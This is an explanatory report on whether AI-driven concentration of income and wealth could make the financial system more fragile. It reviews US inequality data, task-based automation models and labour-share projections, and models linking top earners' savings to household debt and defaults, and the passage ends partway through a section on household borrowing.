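# AI-driven income concentration and the risk of financial crises

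## What income concentration and financial fragility mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may shift income and wealth towards the owners of AI companies and a small group of high earners. Income concentration is a rise in the share of all income going to a small group, usually the top 1, 5 or 10 percent of households. A financial system is fragile when a moderate shock can cause widespread defaults, forced sales or a loss of credit. Whether rapid income concentration would make the system more fragile is an open question. The question is hard to study because AI could strain the financial system whether the technology succeeds or fails.

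### Two different shocks

At the European Central Bank's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, in the summer of 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management said, "If AI overdelivers, it will impact financial stability," and then said the same of AI that underdelivers. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) describes both scenarios.

In one scenario, AI disappoints investors. Slok estimated that technology companies' spending on data centres and chips had added a percentage point to US output. If that spending does not produce the expected profits, AI share prices fall, and some of the firms that borrowed to build cannot repay. Shareholders and the firms' lenders bear the first losses.

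In the second shock, AI works as its makers hope. Machines replace workers in large numbers, unemployment rises, households have less to spend and the economy goes into recession. The losses start with people who live on wages and reach lenders when those people stop paying their mortgages and car loans. The recession could then weaken the case for investing in AI, so the second shock can set off the first.

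The two shocks push concentration in opposite directions. A crash in AI share prices would lower rich households' share of total wealth, at least for a time, because they own most shares. A fall in wages caused by successful AI would raise the share of income going to owners. Concentration could therefore contribute to a crisis in different ways. If AI disappoints, concentration can matter only through its earlier effects, such as higher demand for AI shares. If AI succeeds, the shock is the shift of income away from workers.

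The success of a technology does not protect the people who financed it from losses. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said at Sintra that the internet turned out better than anyone had imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble."

### Income, wealth and the labour share

Income is the flow of wages, interest, rent, dividends and benefits a household receives over a year. Wealth, or net worth, is the stock of what the household owns minus what it owes on a given day. Wealth concentration means that a small group holds a rising share of all net worth. If a founder's shares double in value and she sells none, she becomes much wealthier, but her income as most surveys count it does not rise. Gains from a share-price boom therefore tend to appear in wealth figures well before they appear in income figures.

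The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital. A falling labour share and rising income concentration often go together, but either can happen alone. If every household owned an equal stake in every company, a fall in the labour share would leave the distribution of income roughly unchanged. If a few hundred AI engineers earned enormous salaries, both income concentration and the labour share would rise, since their pay counts as labour income.

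The median and the mean can move in opposite directions. The median is the value for the household in the middle, and the mean is the total divided by the number of households. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Most Shocking Line in the Fed's New Wealth Report*, gives an example from surveys by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Among families headed by someone without a high school diploma, median net worth fell from $41,600 in 2022 to $18,600 in 2025, while the mean rose from $192,100 to $294,300. The typical family in the group became poorer, and a few families at the top gained enough to raise the mean by about half.

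### How unequal the United States is now

The top fifth of US households by income received 52 percent of all income in 2024, and the bottom fifth received 3 percent. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited these Census Bureau figures in a July 2026 speech (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). The figures exclude capital gains, so the top fifth's share is, if anything, too low.

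Wealth is far more concentrated than income. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) lists the shares from the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates for the second quarter of 2026. In the table below, the dollar averages for the top two groups come from *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and the other three are rough calculations from the same totals.

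| Group of US households, by wealth | Share of all household wealth | Average wealth per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | 15.0% | $204 million |
| Rest of the top 1 percent | 17.5% | about $26 million |
| Next 9 percent | 36.4% | about $5.5 million |
| Next 40 percent | 28.8% | about $1 million |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | about $60,000 |

The top tenth holds about 69 percent of wealth. Barr's speech gives 59 percent, which looks like a slip, since the accounts it cites do not support that number. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the top 1 percent owned 31.7 percent, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent combined. The top tenth therefore owned roughly two thirds, which is consistent with the higher figure.

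The top 1 percent's share of US household wealth is the highest since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, mainly because of stocks. Household wealth grew by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and $10.7 trillion of that came from stocks (Megaw, *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*, 2026). At the end of 2025, a record 33 percent of household wealth was in stocks, up from about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, and the richest 10 percent owned about 87 percent of those stocks (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). The top 0.1 percent held 13.6 percent of all wealth at the end of 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*, and 15 percent two and a half years later.

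These figures are estimates, and the most recent are the least certain. The Federal Reserve surveys a sample of families in detail every three years, and in between it has only national totals. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that its staff interpolate between surveys and forecast forward from the latest one. The second-quarter figures came out in September 2026, a month before the results of the 2025 survey, so they probably rest on a projection from the 2022 survey and may change. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the accounts assume every wealth group holds the same mix of shares. The accounts therefore cannot show whether the very rich own more of the AI companies than other rich families do.

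*Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while mean income fell 6 percent. Families near the bottom gained a little and families near the top lost, and the paper concludes that income inequality decreased slightly. The surveys ask about income in the previous year, so they compare 2021 with 2024. 2021 was an exceptional year for cashing in gains on shares, which probably accounts for much of the fall at the top. Even so, the evidence to date shows only that the AI boom has raised wealth concentration, through share prices. Showing that it has also raised income concentration would require data from after 2024.

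Income inequality in the United States is high by international standards but not extreme. Barr cites the World Bank's Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all the income). On that index, the United States was the sixth most unequal country in the G20 group of large economies in 2024. Its incomes are less equal than Germany's or Japan's and more equal than South Africa's or Brazil's.

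### Debt, spending and the interest rate

Household leverage is household debt divided by household income. A family that owes $150,000 and earns $100,000 has leverage of 1.5. Its leverage rises to 2 if it borrows another $50,000 or if its income falls to $75,000. Borrowing raises leverage in a credit boom, whereas a loss of income would raise it for indebted workers whom AI put out of well-paid jobs.

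The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra unit of income or wealth that a household spends. Richer households generally spend a smaller share. If, for illustration, $100 billion a year moves from workers who would spend 70 cents of each extra dollar to shareholders who would spend 20 cents, spending falls by $50 billion a year unless someone else spends more. Companies could make up the difference by investing more, the government by running a larger deficit, or lower-income households by borrowing.

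Lower interest rates are one way to bring about that extra spending. How low they need to go depends on the natural rate of interest, written r* and pronounced "r-star", which is the interest rate, after inflation, at which an economy uses its capacity without inflation rising or falling. When people want to save more and spend less, the natural rate falls, because it takes cheaper credit to persuade others to spend the difference. A central bank can cut rates only so far in response, since people would switch to cash if rates fell much below zero. Heavy investment in data centres, however, uses up savings and pushes the natural rate up. AI could therefore move the natural rate in either direction, and may do both at different times.

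### Defaults, bank capital and what counts as a crisis

A borrower defaults by failing to pay a debt on the agreed terms. The lender rarely loses everything, because it can often sell the house or the equipment behind the loan. Its loss on a group of loans is roughly

loss = amount lent × share of loans in default × share of each defaulted loan that the lender cannot recover.

The losses a bank can absorb depend on its capital, the funding from its owners that it does not have to pay back. A bank might have $100 of loans, funded by $92 of deposits and other borrowing and $8 of capital. If 4 percent of its loans default and it recovers half of each, it loses $2 and has $6 of capital left. At the same recovery rate, 16 percent of its loans would have to default to wipe out its capital. Long before then, depositors and other lenders might lose confidence and withdraw their money, and the bank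 would have to sell assets quickly at low prices. Other holders of the same assets would then take losses too.

Recessions, share-price crashes and financial crises are different events, though people often confuse them. A recession is a broad fall in output and employment lasting months or longer. A share-price crash is a large, fast drop in what investors will pay for companies. A financial crisis is a period of bank failures, runs or rescues that cuts the supply of credit to the economy. The dotcom crash halved the value of large US companies between 2000 and 2002. It came with a mild recession but no wave of bank failures. Most of the investors who lost money had bought shares with their own money. In 2008 the losses were on mortgages and securities made from mortgages, which banks and other firms had bought mainly with borrowed money, and all three events happened together.

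The size of a loss is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A $1 trillion loss for shareholders without debt may do less harm than a $100 billion loss at banks with little capital.

### Why economists suspected a connection

The suspicion that inequality is linked to financial crises comes mostly from two episodes in US history. In tax records, the income share of top earners peaked just before the 1929 crash and the bank failures that followed, and again in 2007, just before the next major banking collapse. Two cases prove little, and economists still dispute whether the link is causal.

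The Federal Reserve's wealth figures show how easy it is to read too much into such a pattern. In early 2003, the average household in the top 0.1 percent had about 5 times the wealth of the average household in the rest of the top 1 percent. Osmonbekov reports that the ratio had risen to 6.3 by late 2007, which fits the suspicion that concentration helped cause the crisis. But it had already reached 6.5 in early 1998, ten years before the banking collapse, and it stood at 7.7 in 2026. A crash can also increase concentration. Beren records that the bottom half's share of wealth peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and drifted down for years before the housing crash pushed it below 1 percent.

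### The chain from AI to a crisis

The claim that AI could cause a financial crisis by increasing inequality has five stages: AI, income concentration, a financial vulnerability, a shock, and a crisis. Each of the four links between them needs its own evidence.

Showing that AI leads to concentration requires evidence that it has changed wages, profits and ownership. A record wealth share at the top is not enough, because share prices also rise for other reasons. Barr found little evidence by July 2026 of job losses across the whole economy, and considered it a real possibility that AI could either narrow or widen inequality.

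A financial vulnerability is a specific weakness, such as high household leverage or AI share prices that depend on the continued optimism of a fairly small number of wealthy holders. Finding one alongside concentrated income does not show that concentration caused it, because both could have a common cause. Cheap credit, for example, raises share prices, which enriches shareholders, and also encourages everyone else to borrow.

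For a crisis to follow, the shock has to hit the particular weak spot. Heavy mortgage debt among office workers would matter a lot if successful AI cut their wages, but little, at first, if AI share prices fell. Loans to data-centre builders, by contrast, are at risk when AI earns less than its investors expected, and may be safe even if AI replaces half the workforce.

Whether the shock becomes a crisis depends on who bears the losses, how much capital they have and how governments and central banks respond. Any link in this chain can fail. If each had about a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in sixteen. The true odds are unknown, but the calculation illustrates the risk of treating good evidence for one link as evidence for the rest.

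AI could also lead to a financial crisis in a country where incomes were fairly equal, if companies borrowed too much to build data centres and their lenders failed. A crash after an AI boom would therefore not be enough to show that inequality had caused it. Showing that would require evidence that borrowing, share prices or defaults would have been lower if income and wealth had been more evenly spread.

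## How AI could concentrate income and wealth

AI could raise the share of income and wealth going to the top in four ways. Machines could take over work that people now do for wages. AI could raise some workers' pay and lower others'. A few AI companies could earn very large profits. Higher profits, or just the expectation of them, would also add mostly to the wealth of the small group that owns most shares.

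AI would lower wages, widen pay gaps and produce exceptional profits only if it worked well, so these effects belong to the shock in which AI succeeds. Share prices, however, can rise on expectations alone, and those gains would vanish if AI disappointed investors.

### Automation and the labour share

Economists usually study automation with a task-based model, in which output combines many tasks, such as reviewing a contract, driving a van or taking a patient's history. Either labour or capital (machines, buildings and software) can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The labour share is the fraction of all spending that goes on tasks people do.

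Suppose an economy spends $100 on ten equally important tasks, $10 on each. People do six of them and capital does four, so the labour share is 60 percent, about the US level. AI then becomes slightly cheaper than people at one task. Firms switch, and the $10 that went to wages now goes to the owners of capital. The labour share falls to 50 percent, even though firms save very little and output hardly grows.

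What happens as AI gets cheaper still depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ (sigma). It measures how strongly buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper. In the standard version of the model, spending on a task is proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − σ. If the price of the AI task halves and all other prices stay the same, the example works out like this:

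| Elasticity (σ) | Spending on the AI task | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.07 | 51.5% |
| 1 | $10 | 50% |
| 2 | $20 | 45.5% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, tasks are complements. If diagnosis becomes very cheap, a hospital still needs nurses and buys only somewhat more diagnosis, so a larger share of its budget goes to nursing. In this case, automating a task lowers the labour share, but improving a machine that already does the task raises it. When σ is above 1, each improvement lowers the labour share further.

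Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that tasks are strong complements, and set the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) at 0.3. Part of their evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to owners of information technology fell from about 4.3 percent in the dotcom years to 3.0 percent. They also estimate, using ChatGPT's research tool, that the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. The task estimates are rough, but they suggest that the split of income between labor and capital changes much less than the share of tasks done by machines.

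That protection lasts only while some essential work still needs people. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the capital share rises to 100 percent if machines eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, the capital share falls towards zero, because machines' work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes on the human tasks. If the human tasks keep dwindling but never run out, the capital share settles near 36 percent. Past data are consistent with all three outcomes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of full automation and found that a much lower labour share was a robust result. Wages could still rise or fall, since a small share of a much larger output may be more than workers earn today.

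*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a growing stock of machines that competes with labour in general, instead of task by task. In this model, more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while the labour share falls.

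New kinds of work could also push the labour share back up. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40 percent if AI creates no new tasks for people and at about 60 percent if new tasks offset the automated ones.

How AI affects wages over the next few years depends in large part on how fast the economy can add capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute of Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, models the US economy to 2030. In its middle scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by about a third. The paper assumes that capital is scarce, so its price rises 4.6 percent and wages end up only 1.9 percent higher than without AI. If firms could add capital without paying more for it, wages would end up 5.5 percent higher.

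The paper's approximate formula for the labour share has three parts. In the middle scenario, the transfer of tasks to capital cuts the labour share by 6.8 percent of its starting level, the growing scarcity value of the remaining human tasks adds back 2 percent, and the higher price of capital takes away another 1.5 percent. The labour share falls from 60 percent of income to about 56 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labour share drops to 45 percent. Korinek and his co-authors attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

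### Which workers gain and which lose

AI could also widen or narrow wage gaps between workers, depending partly on which tasks it takes over. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives two examples. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, which raises employment but holds wages down. Proofreading software takes over the easy part of an editor's job. The remaining work needs more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people do it.

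Better-educated workers use AI most. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. Workers who don't use AI fall behind if it mostly makes its users more productive, but those whose jobs it doesn't affect fare better if it mostly replaces people.

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) tried to add up these effects for the United Kingdom in an IMF working paper, *AI Adoption and Inequality*. They used a survey of the wages, occupations and wealth of 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020. Over 60 percent of workers in the top tenth by income were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with fewer than 20 percent in the bottom tenth. Routine automation, by contrast, mainly affected low earners.

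They put these patterns into a task-based model in which AI raises the share of tasks that capital can do, with larger increases in exposed occupations. This affects households by lowering demand for their work, raising productivity across the economy and raising returns on what they own. The size of the AI shock is an assumption. The basic version assumes that AI raises the capital share between 2014 and 2048 by as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a positive number in the Gini columns means more inequality.

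| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 |
| AI replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 |
| AI also makes some workers more productive | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 |

Wage inequality falls in every AI scenario because high earners lose the most work. Their total income still rises because they own the most shares and other assets whose returns go up. Firms adopt more AI when they can choose how much to use, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. Average wages barely change in any of the four scenarios.

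The wage result comes from the pattern of exposure in the survey, but the wealth result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, savings respond too weakly to bring the return on capital back down, so any shift of income to capital makes the wealthy wealthier. The model also leaves out unemployment, new occupations and workers changing occupation. The sample excludes the self-employed and entrepreneurs, so it misses the founders and owners who could gain the most from AI.

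Korinek and his co-authors find a similar pattern in wages for the United States. In their extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. Everyone within each group earns the same in the model, so it has no separate result for the top 1 percent.

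### Experiments in which weaker workers gain most

The best evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers comes from experiments with people doing work tasks. In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing assignments and let some of them use ChatGPT. The tool cut their time by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant.

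Barr suggests that AI could give many people tutoring, programming help and business skills that they could not otherwise afford. That would make it easier for them to start a business or move into a better job.

These experiments measure output, which does not directly determine income. An employer who finds that a novice with AI can match an expert might raise the novice's pay, or might stop paying extra for experts, as in the taxi example, and keep the savings as profit. Pay gaps would narrow in both cases, but in the second, income would move to the owners. The experiments also compare only people who do the same work and still have their jobs, so they don't measure the effects on people whose employers no longer need them or on income differences between occupations.

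They also tested AI as an assistant, but companies increasingly use it to do the work itself. Korinek and his co-authors report that users appear to hand over a task for the model to carry out in about half of conversations on Claude's website and about three quarters of its use through other software.

### Profits at a few AI companies

If a company can charge far more for AI than it costs to supply, its owners collect the difference. Labour's share of income then falls even if no task has moved from people to machines. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, 2025) argues, in Barr's summary, that AI has features that have concentrated market power in the past. AI depends on data, computing power and improvements to the models, and larger firms can spread the cost of all three over more customers. Barr adds that AI helps to develop better AI, so a firm that is ahead may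 find it easier to stay ahead. If a few firms dominated, productivity would grow more slowly at businesses with poorer access to the best models, and their employees would fall behind too.

AI could instead become a cheap commodity, with many suppliers and most of the gains going to users. So far, falling prices point that way. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent. But a dominant firm could cut prices this fast and still make high profits if its own costs were falling faster. Barhoumi and colleagues also warn that complicated regulation could help the largest firms, which can best afford to comply.

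Investors expect large profits from AI. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that AI firms' share of the total value of US listed companies rose from 24 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025. Strong earnings explain part of the rise. Suppliers of AI hardware have also done well. In South Korea, five firms brought in 43 percent of export earnings in early 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

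### Unequal ownership of shares

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future years. When those expectations rise, shareholders become richer at once, before the profits arrive or any worker loses a job. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* shows that US households' stock wealth has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010.

Movements in share prices only modestly change the richest households' share of total wealth, because these households also own most other assets. With stocks at about a third of US household wealth, a 30 percent rise in share prices would lift the top tenth's share of all wealth from about 69 to about 70.6 percent, and a halving of share prices would cut it to about 65 percent. These rough calculations hold everything else fixed and treat all stocks alike, so they don't account for who owns the AI companies in particular.

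Wealthy households can also reinvest more of their returns, so their lead compounds. Pensions spread some of the gains more widely, but only if their value depends on the market. Rockall and her co-authors treat British pensions that promise a fixed income as safe assets, because their holders gain nothing when shares go up.

### What the data show so far

The effects on jobs are small, and it is hard to tell how much of them AI caused. Aldasoro and colleagues find that employment in US sectors more exposed to AI grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in other sectors between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. They measure exposure by the share of data scientists in a sector's workforce, so some of the gap may reflect a slowdown in technology hiring that had other causes. They also find that unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries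 above the median on the IMF's AI readiness index, and stayed flat in the rest. The better-prepared countries are mostly rich, and many things besides AI affected them in those years.

Lane cites a 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published by Anthropic, that found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed US workers since late 2022, but some signs that employers had slowed their hiring of younger people in exposed occupations. Barr's remark that AI may have made it harder for young people to get started in some jobs is based on the same study, so it isn't independent evidence. Studies of starting pay in exposed occupations have had conflicting results. Lane also reports that firms in the European Union that adopted AI became 4 percent more productive without cutting jobs.

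The US labour share fell mostly before generative AI existed. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, it dropped from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

AI firms have reported strong earnings, but heavy investment has left them with much less spare cash than before. So far, their owners have gained mainly from higher share prices. This is consistent with wealth concentration rising to a record while the latest income surveys show no similar increase in income concentration.

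Fan and Nguyen's *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026) values the time AI saves people at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP, using data on AI use up to February 2026. That time could turn into higher pay, higher profits or a shorter working day, so the total does not show who benefits. In developing countries, a small group of professionals accounts for most AI use, which suggests that the early benefits there go to few people.

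### How fast each measure could move

The table turns the observed changes and the projections into rough annual rates.

| Measure | Observed or projected | Change per year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms' share of US stock market value, 2022–2025 | Observed | +5 |
| Top 0.1 percent's share of US wealth, end of 2023 to mid-2026 | Observed (estimate) | +0.6 |
| US labour share, 2000–2023 | Observed | −0.4 |
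| US labour share to 2030, middle scenario | Projected | −1 |
| US labour share to 2030, extreme scenario | Projected | −4 |
| UK wealth Gini, 2014–2048 | Projected | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| UK wage Gini, 2014–2048 | Projected | 0 to −0.1 |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls about ten times as fast as it did after 2000. The US labour share has not fallen nearly that fast at any time since 1950, and the scenario depends on AI spreading through offices within a few years. The UK projections look slow because they spread a large shift of income to capital over 34 years. That shift could happen faster if firms adopted AI more quickly than they adopted earlier machines.

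Share prices respond first, often within days of news about AI. Hiring can change within months. Pay takes longer because most employers set it about once a year and rarely cut it, so falling demand for office workers would first lead to fewer vacancies and more layoffs. Studies that Korinek and his co-authors cite found that people who lose their jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in their next one. Surveys of household income come later still, so many borrowers could lose income before any official measure of income concentration changes.

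The lack of large effects so far is weak evidence about future effects. The three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Labour market data from 2026 therefore fit the modest and extreme scenarios about equally well.

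## How the savings of the rich become household debt

If AI moves income from workers to owners, the owners will save much of it, and companies, governments or other households will have to invest or borrow those savings. Many of the economists who blame inequality for the 2008 crisis think rich people saved much of their rising incomes and lent a large part of those savings, through banks and funds, to other households, which ended up owing more than they could safely carry.

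This process starts with a lasting shift of income to the rich, so it applies to the shock in which AI succeeds. A boom in AI share prices does not start it, because the boom creates no new cash to lend. Shareholders who sell are paid from the buyers' savings.

Between 1983 and 2007, the share of US income going to the top 5 percent of households rose from 21.8 to 33.8 percent, and household debt doubled from 49 to 98 percent of GDP. *Inequality, Leverage and Crises*, an IMF working paper (Kumhof, Rancière and Winant, 2013), uses household surveys to identify who borrowed. In 1983 the top 5 percent had debts equal to about 80 percent of their annual income, compared with about 62 percent for everyone else. By 2007 the figure had fallen to about 60 percent for the top group and risen to 147 percent for everyone else. The pattern was similar in the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1928, the top 5 percent's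 share of income rose from 27 to 35 percent, and household debt rose from 17 to 37 percent of GDP.

### A model of lenders and borrowers

*Inequality, Leverage, and Crises* (Kumhof, Rancière and Winant, 2015) presents the finished version of a model meant to explain these facts. It has two groups of households, the top 5 percent and the bottom 95 percent, and the top group receives a share of each year's output. The model takes that share as given, so a rise in it could come from AI or from any other cause.

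Top earners in the model value wealth for the status, power or security it brings, as well as for what it can buy. In standard theory, a household spends all of a permanent rise in income because it has no future drop to save for, so top earners would lend nothing extra. Because those in the model also like being wealthy, they save part of the increase, and the only way they can save is by lending to the bottom group.

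Bottom earners do not share this taste for wealth. Because their loss of income is permanent, they should cut their spending, and they have almost no reason of their own to borrow. They borrow because top earners, looking for somewhere to invest their savings, offer slightly lower interest rates. In the long run the rate returns to 4 percent, at which bottom earners will carry almost any amount of debt, so the amount of debt is determined by how much top earners want to lend.

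The 2013 draft gives the borrowers' budget constraint, which limits what each household in the bottom group can spend in a year:

c = y(1 − z)(1 − u) / 0.95 + (p × b − l)

Here c is spending, y is total output, z is the top group's share of it, and u is the part of income that borrowers lose after a default, normally zero. Dividing by 0.95 turns the bottom group's income into income per household. In the last bracket, b is the amount the household promises to repay next year, p is what lenders pay today for each dollar promised, and l is what the household repays this year on last year's loan. At 4 percent interest, p is about 0.96, so a household that promises to repay $50,000 next year gets about $48,000 now. If it rolls over the same debt every year, the bracket is about −$2,000, which is the interest.

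### A small example

Suppose total income is 100 a year and the bottom group earns 70 of it. The top group lends the bottom group 5 a year for ten years at 5 percent interest. Borrowers pay the interest out of their income and don't have to repay the principal.

| Year | Debt at start of year | Interest | New loans | Bottom group's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 74 |
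| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 5 | 72.75 |
| 11 (lending stops) | 50 | 2.5 | 0 | 67.5 |

After ten years the debt is 50, about 71 percent of the borrowers' income. Interest costs them only 2.5 a year, or about 3.6 percent of income. But their spending relied on the new loans, and when those stop, it falls by 7 percent in a single year. Old debt can therefore hold back later demand even when nobody has lost a job or missed a payment.

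Borrowers who also borrowed to pay the interest would owe about 63 after ten years, or 90 percent of their income. If AI then cut the group's income from 70 to 65, a debt of 50 would rise from 71 to 77 percent of income without any new borrowing.

### When borrowers stop paying

In the model, bottom earners decide each year whether to repay in full. Default cancels 10 percent of their debt. It also costs them 4 percent of their income in the first year, and this loss shrinks by about a third each year, for a total of roughly 11 percent of one year's income. Interest rates on the remaining debt also jump, by almost 2.5 percentage points at first.

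Borrowers save more by defaulting when they owe more, but the income they lose by defaulting does not grow with the debt. When they owe 62 percent of their income, as in 1983, a default saves them about 6 percent of a year's income. When they owe 147 percent, it saves them nearly 15 percent.

Borrowers default when

V(default) − V(repay) > ξ

where each V is the value to them of all their present and future spending under that choice, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a further cost of default, such as shame or legal trouble, that varies at random from year to year. If x is the left-hand side, the chance of a default in a given year is

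P = 0.2 / (1 + e^(−25x))

When x is −0.1, repaying is clearly better and P is 1.5 percent, the model's starting value in 1983. When x is −0.045, P is 4.9 percent, the model's value for 2008. When x is zero, defaulting and repaying are equally good and P is 10 percent, which happens in the model when debt reaches about 200 percent of income. An extra dollar of debt therefore adds more risk when debt is already high. A small fall in output that was harmless at the debt levels of 1983 could cause many more borrowers to default at those of 2008.

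The "crisis" in this model is a default on a tenth of household loans and an assumed loss of output. The model has no banks, depositors or runs. In the small example, a 10 percent default would cost the lenders 5, but these rich households have no debts of their own to default on. A financial crisis would need lenders who had borrowed heavily themselves, as in 2008. The model is therefore evidence about how concentration could increase household leverage, which is one vulnerability, but much weaker evidence about the crisis itself.

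### How much of the debt the model explains

Kumhof and his co-authors start the model with the rich's actual income share and the actual debt ratio in 1983, then feed in the actual income share and output for each year up to 2008. They treat changes in the income share as close to permanent, so half of any increase remains after about 700 years. They set the parameters that govern when borrowers default to match the crisis risk that the economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor estimated from 14 countries since 1870. The model's rise in yearly crisis risk, from about 2 to 5 percent, is therefore not independent evidence that inequality causes crises.

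The model's most important setting is how much top earners value wealth. In the 2013 draft, Kumhof and colleagues picked the value that best reproduced the growth of debt after 1983. With that value, the bottom group's debt in the model rose from 62.3 to 143.2 percent of income. This is close to the 147 percent in the surveys, but the match is weak evidence for the model because the value was chosen to produce it. The published version is a better test because it uses separate evidence that top earners save about 40 cents of each extra dollar. *Income inequality causes higher debt leverage among all but the richest households* (Kumhof 2015), a summary for general readers, reports that this version explains about three quarters of the increase in debt between 1983 and 2008. The same summary puts the model's 2008 ratio at 138.8 percent, which would be nearer nine tenths of the increase in the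 surveys, so three quarters is the safer estimate.

Even that is an upper limit on the effect of inequality, because in the model every dollar top earners save becomes household debt. They can't buy shares, government bonds or factories. The model also has no foreign lenders, house prices or central bank.

The model has predicted household debt poorly since 2008. Kumhof predicted that the bottom group's debt would rise from about 140 to about 180 percent of income over the decade after the crisis, and that only a fall in inequality could reduce it for long. Instead, US household debt fell relative to income, even though inequality did not return to its early-1980s level. Some of the savings of the rich must have gone somewhere the model leaves out.

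### Where the savings went

*The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) traces the savings of the rich using US tax records from 1963 to 2019. Rich people rarely lend to other households directly. Instead, they hold bank deposits, money-market funds, bonds and shares in companies that hold financial assets. The paper follows the money through each of these layers to the final borrower, a method called "unveiling".

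Suppose a rich household puts $1,000 into a money-market fund. The fund puts $400 into government bonds and lends $600 to a bank, which uses 80 percent of its funding for mortgages and the rest for loans to companies. Tracing the money through the fund and the bank, a process called unveiling, shows that the household ultimately holds $480 of other people's mortgages, $400 of government debt and $120 of company debt. Doing this for the whole economy requires data on what each type of institution holds and who owns that institution, and an estimate of the top 1 percent's share of each asset.

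Saving by the top 1 percent has surged since the 1980s. Mian and colleagues find that the increase is comparable in size to the "global saving glut", the flow of foreign savings into US assets that many economists blame for cheap credit before 2008. They conclude that it raised demand for safe assets by as much. Before 2008 the extra saving financed much of the growth in middle-class borrowing, and after 2008 it financed the growth of federal debt.

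That second finding explains most of the model's failed forecast. The rich kept saving, but the government replaced households as the main borrower. This matters a great deal for financial fragility because a homeowner who can't pay defaults within months, while the US government can raise taxes or borrow more in a currency it issues. But taxpayers now owe the debt, and it may leave the government less room to help in the next crisis.

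Tracing the money shows who ended up holding the debt, but not what would have happened if the rich had saved less. Foreign investors might have bought the same mortgages at a slightly higher interest rate, or families might have borrowed less and bought cheaper houses. The tracing is therefore strong evidence that the savings and the debt were connected, but weaker evidence that the savings caused the borrowing.

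### Poorer households in unequal places borrowed less

*Greater Inequality and Household Borrowing* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2020) found that between 2000 and 2012, poorer households in the United States borrowed less where inequality was higher. If inequality drove borrowing, they should have borrowed more.

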